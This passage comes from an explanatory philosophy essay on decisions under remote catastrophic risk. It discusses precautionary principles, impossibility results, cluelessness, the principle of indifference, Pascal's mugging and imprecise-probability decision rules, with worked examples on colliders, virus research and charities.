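The expected-value argument for caution is less vulnerable to this objection, because a catastrophe that is a thousand times less likely counts for a thousand times less. Rendall uses this point to defend action on climate change. He grants that emissions cuts could cause permanent impoverishment, but thinks high emissions are much more likely to do so. Ruining the planet would be an enormous but finite loss, so the difference in probability still matters.

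He illustrates the part of Pascal's reasoning that still holds with a case adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman. Two advisers disagree about the chance that your house will burn down. One puts it at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 1,000, and you think the first has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Insurance costs $200 and offers a payout you value at $500,000. Averaging the two opinions gives a probability of 0.00046 and an expected payout of $230, so you should insure, although you would not if you followed only the adviser you find more convincing. If your confidence in the first adviser rose to 70 per cent, the expected payout would fall to $185 and you should not insure. A possibility you think unlikely can therefore change what you should do, as Pascal believed, but only if its probability is high enough.

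### Versions that forbid every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to what he called the strong precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation carries possible risks of its own, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein's argument covers lesser harms as well as the potentially catastrophic remedies Manson discusses, which makes the contradiction even harder to avoid.

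The problem arises with serious proposals as well as silly stories. In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Tang and Kemp (2024) think major unforeseen environmental effects are highly unlikely, though ultimately unknown. They are more concerned that another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm, could stop the spraying. The warming it had held back would then return quickly, and people already struggling to survive would face a second catastrophe. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both spraying, because of this danger, and not spraying, because of the danger from warming.

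The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the charge to proposals to halt research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions of the principle strong enough to justify such restrictions give contradictory instructions, while weaker versions don't justify them. The Rio wording is a weak version. *Precautions & nature* describes such versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object", but a government could accept the Rio wording and still decide to do nothing for some reason other than scientific uncertainty.

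The economist Alan Randall answered that Sunstein had attacked a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and past cases such as asbestos suggest that the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equal. Restricting the principle to severe dangers isn't enough, since Manson's catastrophe principle has that restriction and still faces the objection. The past cases are a better answer, but only for a principle that lets people compare the two dangers, which the strong version doesn't.

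### Restricting the principle to credible threats

Stephen Gardiner's version starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities and can be absurdly cautious. If one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on luck, and another is worth 15 or 5, maximin selects the first even if the chance of getting 5 is tiny. Gardiner therefore uses the rule only when four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, are met:

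- People have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition is meant to exclude stories like the path from emissions cuts to nuclear war. The second condition seems to exclude speculative upsides only when they are extra gains, since people who care little about such gains won't run a terrible risk to get them. Like Kent's appeal to risk aversion, it fails if the collider might lead to a discovery that saves everyone from some other disaster. The worst outcome is then that everyone dies, whether the collider runs or is cancelled, so maximin favors neither option. Cancelling the collider is the cautious choice only if strangelets are a realistic threat and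 the other disaster is not.

Rendall considers a threat credible if it has a well-understood causal mechanism. Climate change meets this standard because physics explains why more greenhouse gas warms the planet, and both theory and observation suggest that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. He thinks only a few other apocalyptic threats, notably nuclear war, currently meet it. He is less sure what to do about the rest. For example, television broadcasts might attract aliens who destroy the Earth or aliens who save it, and it would be surprising if the two probabilities were exactly equal. Rendall finds it absurd at first sight to let the difference decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*, but he does not dismiss the question altogether.

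Requiring a known mechanism helps rule out invented stories, but it does not show that a harm is likely. David Resnik, who defends a version of the principle for plausible threats, points out that a threat can be scientifically plausible and still be almost certain not to happen. Economists might produce a respectable model in which rapid emissions cuts lead to economic collapse and war. Both threats would pass the test, and Manson's contradiction would arise again.

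The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with the contradiction more directly. In his version, the principle can't justify a remedy that it would also count against under the same conditions. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to rule out emissions, it also rules out emissions cuts, so the principle can't justify the cuts. If the knowledge condition requires a scientifically plausible mechanism for the harm, the principle rules out high emissions but may allow gradual cuts. It probably rules out aerosol injection too, because scientists can explain how that might lead to disaster. A milder remedy, such as a temporary pause that keeps the choice open, is sometimes allowed when a harsher one isn't.

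Steel's requirement removes the contradiction but doesn't guarantee an answer. If every option, including doing nothing, could plausibly lead to catastrophe, no remedy meets the requirement. People can then raise the standard of evidence until one option passes, but they need a reason for choosing that standard besides getting the answer they want.

Turner and Hartzell use the term "threshold problem" for the difficulty of setting the standard. Nearly every fear meets a low standard, but a high one makes the principle useless in cases of scientific uncertainty, the cases it was designed for. They see a similar difficulty with the remedy: the less people know about how an activity causes harm, the less they know which precautions would prevent it. People could also nearly always take some further precaution. Limiting the remedy to cost-effective measures solves that problem, but it requires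 the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the principle's supporters were trying to avoid.

After trying several rewordings, Turner and Hartzell conclude that the precautionary principle is plausible only because it is vague. That seems too pessimistic about Steel's version, which is fairly precise and avoids Manson's contradiction. But Turner and Hartzell's point about thresholds still applies to it.

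### Invented benefits

The knowledge condition in these principles concerns harms. Benefits enter the decision later, when someone asks what would be lost by adopting the remedy. A regulator might therefore demand good evidence that a collider is dangerous and then count an imaginary discovery as a loss from closing it. If anything, applying the threshold only to harms makes it easier for speculative benefits to outweigh them.

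The same threshold has to apply to both harms and benefits if it is to block invented benefits. In the climate case, warming would stay in the calculation because it has a known mechanism. A story in which some unspecified invention of the fossil-fuel economy saves humanity would drop out, so merely imagining such a benefit would no longer be enough to cancel the harm.

In the collider case, an even-handed threshold would probably exclude both possibilities, because the discovery that saves 6 billion people has no known mechanism and established physics counts against dangerous strangelets. The decision would then depend on ordinary benefits and costs, which favour running the machine. The threshold therefore protects the case for caution from speculative benefits only where evidence already supports the danger, because it also excludes speculative dangers, and with them the main reason for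 caution.

A rule that treats the strangelet risk as zero because the evidence is weak would ignore Kent's 120 expected deaths, just as it would ignore a real chance of a life-saving discovery. To avoid both errors, people have to estimate the probabilities, or at least judge which is larger.

### What the impossibility results prove

Even a precautionary principle with a well-chosen threshold may conflict with other rules of reasonable choice. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it does, and Stefánsson strengthened his argument in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018). Stefánsson considers people who want to avoid catastrophe but accept that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for some small increase in catastrophic risk. In his example, most people support artificial intelligence research despite warnings of catastrophe, because of benefits such as better medical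 diagnosis and fewer road deaths.

Suppose these people also hold that one must always prefer the safer of two policies when the difference in risk is large enough. Stefánsson's proof needs only judgements about what is more or less likely, but numbers make it easier to follow. Let a difference of ten in a million be large enough, and take four policies:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
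|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | Modest |
| B | 5 in a million | Larger |
| C | 9 in a million | Larger still |
| D | 13 in a million | Largest |

Each step down the table adds only four in a million to the risk, and the extra benefits make up for it. So B is at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C. If preferences are transitive, meaning that rankings carry over along a chain, then D is at least as good as A. But D is riskier than A by twelve in a million, so A is better under the precautionary rule. The commitments to precaution, to some trade-offs and to transitivity can't all be right.

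One could instead set a fixed limit on total risk, such as ten in a million. Suppose a regulator is considering two pesticides for different crops. Each would raise the risk from its own crop from one to six in a million, with benefits that make up for the increase. Each pesticide is acceptable on its own, but together they raise the total risk from two to twelve in a million. That is over the limit, so the regulator has to reject the combination, even if the pesticides don't interact. Stefánsson proves that a limit of this kind, combined with some trade-offs, conflicts with the rule that an option at least as good in every separate part is at least as good overall.

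This second conflict is easier to accept. A regulator with a fixed budget for risk might reasonably approve one pesticide and refuse the next. But Stefánsson points out that the regulator could not then safely judge chemicals one at a time as farmers applied to use them. In principle, it would have to consider every chemical anyone might ever propose.

Defenders of precaution can respond to these results by giving up transitivity, though few people find that attractive, or by accepting the fixed limit and its practical drawbacks. They can also restrict the principle to cases of complete ignorance, where nobody can say even which outcome is more likely. Stefánsson's results don't apply there, but he thinks such cases are very rare. For instance, someone might have reason to judge that aerosol injection lowers the risk from warming by more than it raises the risk of something unforeseen, without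 putting a number on either. Finally, defenders can treat the principle as guidance on what to believe or how to reach decisions, instead of as a rule for choosing between policies.

The remaining option is to reject trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's argument assumes a common scale for catastrophes and ordinary benefits, which a supporter of precaution need not accept. Steel objected that people who have only rough categories, such as "good" and "catastrophic", can't say what increase in one would exactly balance an increase in the other. Stefánsson's proof doesn't need an exact balance, only benefits that are at least sufficient. He considers the view that they could never be sufficient too implausible to discuss seriously.

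Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, goes further by dropping the assumption that people can rank all outcomes or compare all likelihoods. His main result combines a precautionary rule, under which an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe is never acceptable, with the claim that such an option is acceptable in at least one case. These contradict each other, so the proof is very short. The result is still useful because it shows that appealing to values that can't be compared does not help a defender of the rule, who still has to deny that there is even one exception.

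Stewart also considers a stricter rule, under which two policies equally likely to cause a catastrophe must both be acceptable. He shows that this conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, one should choose the policy more likely to lead to the less terrible catastrophe. A defender can easily avoid the conflict by dropping the demand that both be acceptable. Stewart suggests combining trade-offs with precaution in two steps. People would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities, and then choose the most cautious of these.

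## When may two unknown probabilities be treated as equal?

Two probabilities can both be unknown without being equal. To cancel the strangelet risk exactly with a gain of the same size, a supporter of the collider needs the unknown probability of the life-saving discovery, *q*, to equal the unknown probability of disaster, *p*. The usual reason for setting them equal is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favor one over another.

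### Counting the possibilities

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates the principle with a coin. You know that someone is about to flip it but nothing else that bears on the result, not even whether the coin is fair. A credence of one half in heads seems right, since any other credence would favour one side for no reason. More generally, if exactly one of *n* possibilities is true and the evidence favours none of them, each gets a credence of 1/*n*.

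Treating unknown probabilities as equal gives different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. In lecture slides, Greaves imagines taking a book from a shelf and asks how likely it is to have a red cover. If the options are red and not red, equal probabilities suggest a credence of 1/2, but if the options are red, green, blue, yellow and something else, they suggest 1/5 on the same evidence.

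The probabilities assigned to the collider's outcomes also depend on how the possibilities are divided. If they are a disaster, a life-saving discovery and neither, each gets 1/3. A supporter could split the discovery into a new source of energy, a medical treatment and a defence against asteroids, making five possibilities and giving the discovery 3/5 and the disaster 1/5. A critic could reverse these figures by keeping the discovery whole and splitting the disaster into a strangelet, a black hole and a collapse of the vacuum. Nobody would believe any of these numbers, but each comes from applying the principle of indifference to a list that looks reasonable.

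Continuous quantities are harder to handle because people can measure them on different scales. Spreading belief over the range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, with equal weight for every factor of ten, gives an average probability of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. Spreading it evenly over the probabilities themselves gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times as much. Both methods can seem to express no opinion. Someone who used one scale for the harm and the other for the benefit would get a large net gain or loss from the choice of scales alone.

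Many philosophers have concluded that the principle of indifference is false. Greaves thinks they go too far, because science depends on reasoning of this kind. When statisticians use a medical trial to estimate how likely a treatment is to help, they usually start from a "flat" prior, which favours no answer before the data come in. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about what a test result means. Greaves believes some restricted version of the principle is true. She admits nobody yet knows how to state it, but thinks we can recognise some of the cases it covers.

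### Lenman and the old lady

The philosopher James Lenman (2000) used the trouble with indifference to attack consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. *The Cluelessness Objection* illustrates his worry with a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman. She turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen this, and Lenman argued that we are in much the same position with almost everything we do. If we have no idea what most consequences of our acts will be, a theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide us.

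Even trivial acts have this problem. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. As Greaves describes it, you both then reach every later point on your journeys at a slightly different time and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. These effects grow with time, and many matter more than helping the old lady cross safely.

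Greaves shows that the good and bad effects of an act will almost certainly not balance out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one. The expected total is zero, but the actual total will typically be about 80 lives above or below zero. With a million effects, the typical gap grows to about 800. We therefore have hardly any idea whether an act such as helping an old lady across the road will turn out for the best.

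Expected value is a different matter. Let *r* be your credence that a murderous dictator will arise in the next century if you help the old lady but not if you walk on. Let *s* be your credence that he will arise if you walk on but not if you help. If the dictator would cost *V* lives, these possibilities change the expected value of helping by

(*s* − *r*)*V*

For every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is a matching and equally plausible story in which walking on leads to him. Greaves concludes that *r* and *s* should be equal. The dictator then cancels out of the calculation, however large *V* is, and your original reason for helping remains. This is simple cluelessness, which means ignorance of an act's remote effects when the evidence about them is symmetric between the options.

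Lenman had anticipated this sort of reply and called it "a sophistry" to treat total ignorance of enormous consequences like knowledge that there are none. Chappell answers him in an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Chappell imagines a magic box that will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one if you open it, and you have no clue which. Unlike an empty box, it should make you extremely anxious and leave you wanting to know more. But if you can't find out more, the anxiety gives you no reason to prefer opening it to leaving it shut.

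Chappell also doubts that he needs a principle of indifference. Someone who says that a rescued child might be an ancestor of the next Hitler has given no reason to revise the expected value of the rescue until they show that the rescue raises the risk of another Hitler. Chappell seems right about the burden of proof, but we still need Greaves's stronger claim to criticise someone who gives a credence of 0.9 to the rescue leading to a dictator while admitting that nothing supports this.

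Greaves's argument does not cover every remote danger. She counts a disaster among an act's foreseeable effects if it is definitely more likely after that act than after another, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. Strangelets from the collider are an example, because if the collider can make them at all, running it is more dangerous than leaving it off.

### Yim's objection

Greaves contrasts simple cluelessness with complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides that nobody can weigh precisely. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails because apparently simple cases turn out to be complex. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up to be more charitable, and some may support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good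 as possible with its resources. Greaves uses that movement's projects as examples of complex cluelessness.

This story has no precise counterpart, because walking past an old lady is not as likely to inspire generosity in her grandchildren as helping her is. Yim therefore seems right that few acts are simple in every respect. But we can still consider the remote effects separately, ignoring the dictator stories because they balance and counting the one about the grandchildren. Yim's point is a stronger objection to dismissing the whole distant future at once, since a single unbalanced effect could be much larger than the immediate good of helping her.

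### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use similar reasoning to protect Pascal's wallet. Their paper continues Bostrom's dialogue. At first Pascal tries to lower his probability as the promise grows. He puts his chance of actually getting *x* days of bliss at

1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

so that no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he offers *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently offering the same. The expected value now grows without limit. Pascal could switch to a probability that falls even faster, but his only reason for choosing it would be that it lets him keep his wallet.

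A better reply to the mugger is that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. This is outlandish, but so is the mugger's offer, and Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely. As in the many-gods objection to the wager, either choice could bring a remote reward, though the mugger mentioned only the one he offered.

Hiller and Hasan call a possibility salient once a person has taken it into account in a decision. When a new possibility becomes salient, the person may set it aside if a symmetrical, previously unnoticed possibility cancels its expected value. The two possibilities can be different events. If Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, which is less likely if he keeps it. But if he keeps it, it might fly into his own sink, and as far as anyone can tell, that is equally likely. A series of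 remote possibilities can be set aside in this way if each has a counterpart in a matching series.

A probability's small size does not by itself justify ignoring it. Suppose the mugger might be about to knock Pascal out. We can divide this danger into a blow that lands ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, a blow that lands a quadrillionth of a second later, and so on. Each blow has a tiny probability, perhaps smaller than Pascal's chance of getting the promised bliss. If he ignored all tiny probabilities, he would ignore every blow and stand still. But backing away makes each blow less likely and makes no matching set of blows more likely, so it is sensible for him to take several steps back.

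Emissions from driving fail the test for the same reason. The greenhouse gases from one journey have a slight chance of making the world worse and some chance of making it better, but harm is more likely. Pascal should therefore count the risk, although the benefit of getting to work may outweigh it. Hiller and Hasan apply the same condition to Balfour's argument that remote dangers should govern even our smallest choices. Their reply works only where those dangers have symmetrical counterparts, as they think at least some do. It would not work if, for example, one of Balfour's two shops were next to an embassy and driving there were therefore more likely to end in a collision with a diplomat.

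### How close does the match have to be?

Hiller and Hasan's argument requires the two sides to have the same total expected value, and small differences matter when the stakes are vast. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007. He thought rival gods were an easy answer to Pascal's original wager because infinite rewards are all the same size. In his own version the stakes are finite, so even a tiny difference between the probabilities will decide the matter. He was thinking of an AI that would calculate the probabilities and act on that difference, even though a person would laugh at the mugger.

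How closely the two probabilities must match depends on *pV*, the probability on each side multiplied by the number of lives at stake. A mismatch of one part in *pV* makes a difference of one expected life. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and a probability of one in a quadrillion, *pV* is 10, so two probabilities that match to within 10 per cent leave a difference of at most one expected life. If the probability is one in 100 million, the two must match to within one part in 100 million. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, so the margin of error would have to be too small to write out in ordinary decimals.

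Readers of the post discussed whether any two possibilities could match so closely. One argued that there is no reason to avoid typing QWERTYUIOP, because if our world is a simulation, typing it might cause enormous suffering in the world outside but might equally well save lives there. In another comment, a reader accepted this about the keys but not about the mugger, because his threat is at least slight evidence. Another doubt about the keys was that whoever runs the simulation might have planted the thought of that particular sequence, in which case even thinking of a possibility could be very weak evidence for it.

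Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words are evidence against him. Write *S* for the hypothesis that he has superpowers and *M* for the fact that he is trying to get Pascal's wallet. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

P(*S* | *M*) = P(*M* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*M* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*M* | not *S*) P(not *S*)]

Someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need ten livres, so a man who promises them in exchange for a wallet becomes less credible by making the offer. Suppose a being with such powers would ask for a wallet with probability one in a million, and an ordinary man in an alley would do so with probability one in a thousand. If the probability that the man had superpowers was 10⁻¹⁵ before he spoke, it is now about 10⁻¹⁸.

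This is a good reason to doubt his powers, but it does not make the two sides equal. Pascal also has to ask whether a mugger who did have such powers would be more likely to reward him for paying than for refusing. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader observed that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that what we know about people may not apply to a being from outside our universe. If the mugger's word makes a reward for paying even slightly more likely, he can promise enough to make that difference decisive. Hiller and Hasan have to judge that all the possible rewards for refusing are together worth at least as much as the mugger's offer. This is plausible, but less secure than Greaves's judgement about the old lady, where the two stories differ only in which act leads to the dictator.

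Hiller and Hasan's view leaves room for Pascal to change his mind. Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* warns against setting a probability too low. Someone who assigns a probability below one in a googolplex to a stranger's offer to save a googolplex of lives would apparently have to keep disbelieving it even if the stranger snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared. On Hiller and Hasan's view, such a display could be evidence for this mugger but not for his imaginary rivals. Their probabilities would then no longer be equal, and Pascal would have to reconsider.

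### Schwitzgebel's dolphins

Schwitzgebel, whose calculation made nuclear war look good for humanity's survival, has also applied the idea of balance to the next billion years. His dolphin argument, a case for voluntary human extinction, starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. One possible explanation is that technological civilisations soon destroy themselves. That would support his assumption that humanity will ruin the planet unless it first dies out peacefully and leaves the Earth to dolphins and other animals.

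The figures that made extinction look twice as good assume that humanity has no chance of lasting. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving for the whole billion years, carrying on is about as good as dying out, and any higher chance makes it better. Schwitzgebel replies that a better species might take our place. The descendants of dolphins or bonobos might be as intelligent as we are but care more about play, art and love and less about technology and conquest, which could give them a better chance of lasting. If their lives would be as valuable as ours, our chance of surviving would have to be higher than theirs by up to half a percentage point for carrying on to be better. Nobody can estimate either chance nearly that accurately.

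Schwitzgebel doesn't want humanity to die out. He sets such stories against the hopeful ones until neither side seems stronger, as the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus did with opposing arguments. He suggests one way to put this in numbers. Suppose a nuclear war now would make the next billion years either better or worse by an amount *x*. Whatever *x* is, one's credence that the war would make them better should be exactly 50 per cent. Gains and losses of every size then cancel, so the distant future doesn't affect the decision.

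He also offers a rule that does not require exact balance. Unless there is good enough evidence to the contrary, one could assume that an act's effect over a billion years has the same expected value as its effect in the short to medium term. A war that is terrible for the next few generations would then count as terrible in the long run too. This rule can never reverse a judgement based on the near future. However, it is a convention for dealing with ignorance, not evidence about the distant future.

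The 50 per cent figure is hard to justify. In the comments on *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Schwitzgebel gave a clear case of symmetry, whether the number of stars is odd or even, but admitted that exact symmetry is difficult to argue for in scenarios as complex as these. Greaves's argument about the old lady does not help him, because a story about intelligent dolphins and a story about humans settling other planets depend on different assumptions about evolution, technology and self-destruction. Greaves also points out that inconclusive arguments for and against a claim do not require anyone to give it a credence of one half.

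Chappell presumes that greater abilities are good by default. Saving and improving lives makes humanity richer and better at solving problems, so this presumption gives a reason to expect an imbalance. Schwitzgebel objected that short-term and long-term interests often conflict, as when someone drinks a third beer or spends his retirement money. Chappell replied that these examples all reduce a person's wealth or abilities, so they don't show that increasing either is bad.

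Chappell's presumption is more convincing for a nuclear war, which would destroy much of what people need to recover from later disasters, than for a powerful new technology, which might cause such a disaster. Schwitzgebel himself accepts an exception to treating the unknown probabilities as equal. He grants that if an act would obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably expect it to make the next billion years much worse. An act with a small chance of obliterating the Earth should then also count as worse in expectation, unless something else compensates.

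### Swapping the acts

Equal credences are reasonable when no known mechanism or record of past cases suggests that an outcome is more likely to follow from an act than from its alternative. For example, a dictator might arise because you helped an old lady or because you walked past her.

Suppose a laboratory proposes to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily between people. The altered virus might escape and kill everyone, which cannot happen if the laboratory never makes it. A similar virus might evolve in nature, but it could do so whether or not the laboratory goes ahead. There is also precedent for escape, since laboratory workers have caught diseases they were studying and passed them on. The danger is therefore greater if the work proceeds, even if nobody can say by how much.

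A supporter might say that the work could lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves humanity from another disaster. But the researchers might also make such a discovery in whatever they do instead of studying the virus. The supporter has given no reason to think either outcome is more likely. A record of useful discoveries in virus research would favor the project only if it were better than the record of the work that would replace it.

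Equal credences are reasonable here, but they do not make the benefit cancel the risk. They make it cancel against the same benefit on the other side of the choice. For illustration, let the altered virus have a 10⁻⁸ chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and let the unforeseen discovery have a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving them whichever project the researchers choose:

| | Alter the virus | Do other research |
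|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from the altered virus | 80 | 0 |
| Expected lives saved by an unforeseen discovery | 80 | 80 |
| Net expected lives saved | 0 | 80 |

Comparing the two projects shows the expected loss of 80 lives, even though the middle column alone shows a perfect cancellation. In the break-even formula, *q* has to be the amount by which the act raises the probability of the benefit, and the supporter has given no reason to think this amount is above zero.

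The two discoveries needn't be exactly equally likely in this example, because altering the virus would have to double the chance of a discovery, from 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, to make up for the danger. But if the supporter imagines a benefit a thousand times larger, raising that chance by one part in a thousand would be enough, and nobody can rule out so small a difference. The test works well against an invented benefit about as large as the danger, but much less well if people can make the benefit as large as they like.

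Suppose instead that the benefit is specific, and the altered virus would help researchers prepare a vaccine against a strain that may soon evolve in nature. This benefit belongs in the calculation because a mechanism connects it to the work, and unrelated research would not produce the same vaccine. But indifference gives no reason to set its probability equal to that of an escape, because the evidence about vaccines differs from the evidence about laboratory accidents. Comparing the two requires estimates of how often laboratories let viruses escape, how likely the natural strain is to appear, and whether researchers could make the vaccine without creating the virus first.

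## What if the probabilities cannot be given as numbers?

There are specific reasons for and against altering the virus, since the altered virus might help researchers make a vaccine but might also escape. There is no agreed way to turn accident records and hopes for a vaccine into numbers precise enough to compare.

This is an example of complex cluelessness. Greaves gives three conditions for it: there is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, there is some reason to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

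Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rate it highly because good data show that bednets save young children. But saving children also affects the size of the population, partly because they grow up to have children of their own and partly because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Greaves thinks we can neither dismiss nor accept the idea that these effects on population do more harm than saving the children does good.

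Swapping the acts doesn't help with the bednets as it did with the old lady and the dictator, because exchanging the acts in the case for overpopulation doesn't produce the case for underpopulation. The further effects of the bednets therefore don't cancel. Nobody can tell whether their total is positive or negative, and treating it as zero would be as arbitrary as picking any other number.

### Ranges of probability

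An imprecise probability is a credence represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A $100 bet on red is therefore worth $33 in expectation, while the same bet on black is worth between nothing and $67.

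Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second only if it is above 1/3. No single probability fits both choices, but both are understandable from someone who dislikes betting at unknown odds.

Now suppose the altered virus has a probability *p* of escaping and killing a billion people. The work also raises the chance of a vaccine that saves a billion people by an amount *q*. The evidence is so poor that all anyone can say about *p* and *q* is that each lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², and any value of one could go with any value of the other. The project changes the expected number of lives saved by

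(*q* − *p*) × 10⁹

which runs from −9,999,000 to +9,999,000, or from about −10 million to about +10 million.

Suppose the project would also save 1,000 people for certain, by improving the treatment of a known disease. If *p* and *q* were exactly equal, those 1,000 lives would be enough to favor the project. With ranges for *p* and *q*, adding those lives only moves the result to between −9,998,000 and +10,000,000, so the project may still be either a great good or a disaster. The certain gain would have to be nearly 10 million lives to favor the project clearly.

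The answer changes if *p* and *q* rise and fall together. They might if both depend on how easily this kind of virus spreads, since a more contagious virus is more dangerous if it escapes, and a vaccine against it is more useful. If *q* always equals *p*, the two sides cancel whatever their value, leaving the certain gain of 1,000 lives. If *q* is always twice *p*, the project is worth between 1,000 and 5 million lives before counting the certain gain, so it is clearly beneficial, though by an uncertain amount. But a rough connection isn't enough, because if *q* can differ from *p* by 10 per cent, the difference at the top of the range can still be a million lives either way.

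Ranges that don't overlap can also settle the choice. If *p* lay between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and *q* between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the project's expected net loss would be at least 899,000 lives for every combination. But if a supporter imagines a benefit a thousand times larger, the expected gain would be anywhere from 1 million to 100 million lives, and the sign of the expected value could be unknown again.

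### What different rules recommend

When expected values are ranges, the rule "choose the option with the highest expected value" does not always settle the choice. Philosophers and economists have proposed several replacements, which give different answers in the virus case. The table assigns a value of zero to refraining from the project and includes the certain 1,000 lives.

| Rule | Result for the project | Recommendation |
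|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Better than refraining on some values of *p* and *q*, worse on others | Either option is permissible |
| Worst case | −9,998,000 | Refrain |
| Hurwicz mixture, 40% weight on the best case | −1,998,800 | Refrain |
| Hurwicz mixture, 50% weight on the best case | +1,000 | Go ahead |
| Hurwicz mixture, 60% weight on the best case | +2,000,800 | Go ahead |

Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. The rule permits both taking the risk and being cautious, and does not rank them. Mogensen likes that it yields no preference where the evidence supports none.

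Greaves worries that a rule like this makes the choice seem too easy. The donkey known as Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people would just pick one without unease, but many feel uneasy when facing complex cluelessness. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She also considers a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no alternative does better on *any* assignment in the set. Running the virus project and refraining both fail that test, so under it the laboratory would act wrongly whatever it did.

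Maximality can also go wrong over a series of choices. Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Each has an expected value between −$5 and +$10, so maximality permits you to refuse each one. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both seems irrational.

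The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maxmin, compares options by their lowest expected value. It forbids the virus project because refraining has a guaranteed value of zero. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He adds that the rule can lead people to pay to avoid free information.

A less extreme rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. The virus project passes if the weight on the best case is above about 0.49995, so anyone even slightly more pessimistic than that should refuse it. At exactly 50 per cent, the vast gain and loss cancel, and the project passes because of the certain 1,000 lives. The cancellation depends on the chosen weight and the matching ranges. Raising the upper limit for *q* to 2 × 10⁻² would make the project look 5 million lives better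 at the same weight.

The worst-case rule and the Hurwicz mixture can give a different answer if one counts total deaths. Suppose the vaccine would stop a natural strain that otherwise has a probability *q* of killing a billion people. Refraining then leads to between 1,000 and 10 million expected deaths. The project prevents those deaths and also saves 1,000 people for certain, but it risks an escape, for which the expected deaths have the same range. The project's best and worst cases are therefore each 1,000 lives better than those of refraining, so the worst-case rule and every Hurwicz mixture recommend going ahead. Maximality gives the same answer as before, because it compares the options on one probability assignment at a time.

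As with maximin and the collider, worst-case reasoning reliably favours caution only if the cautious option is itself safe.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen applies maximality to a seemingly easy choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for less than $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

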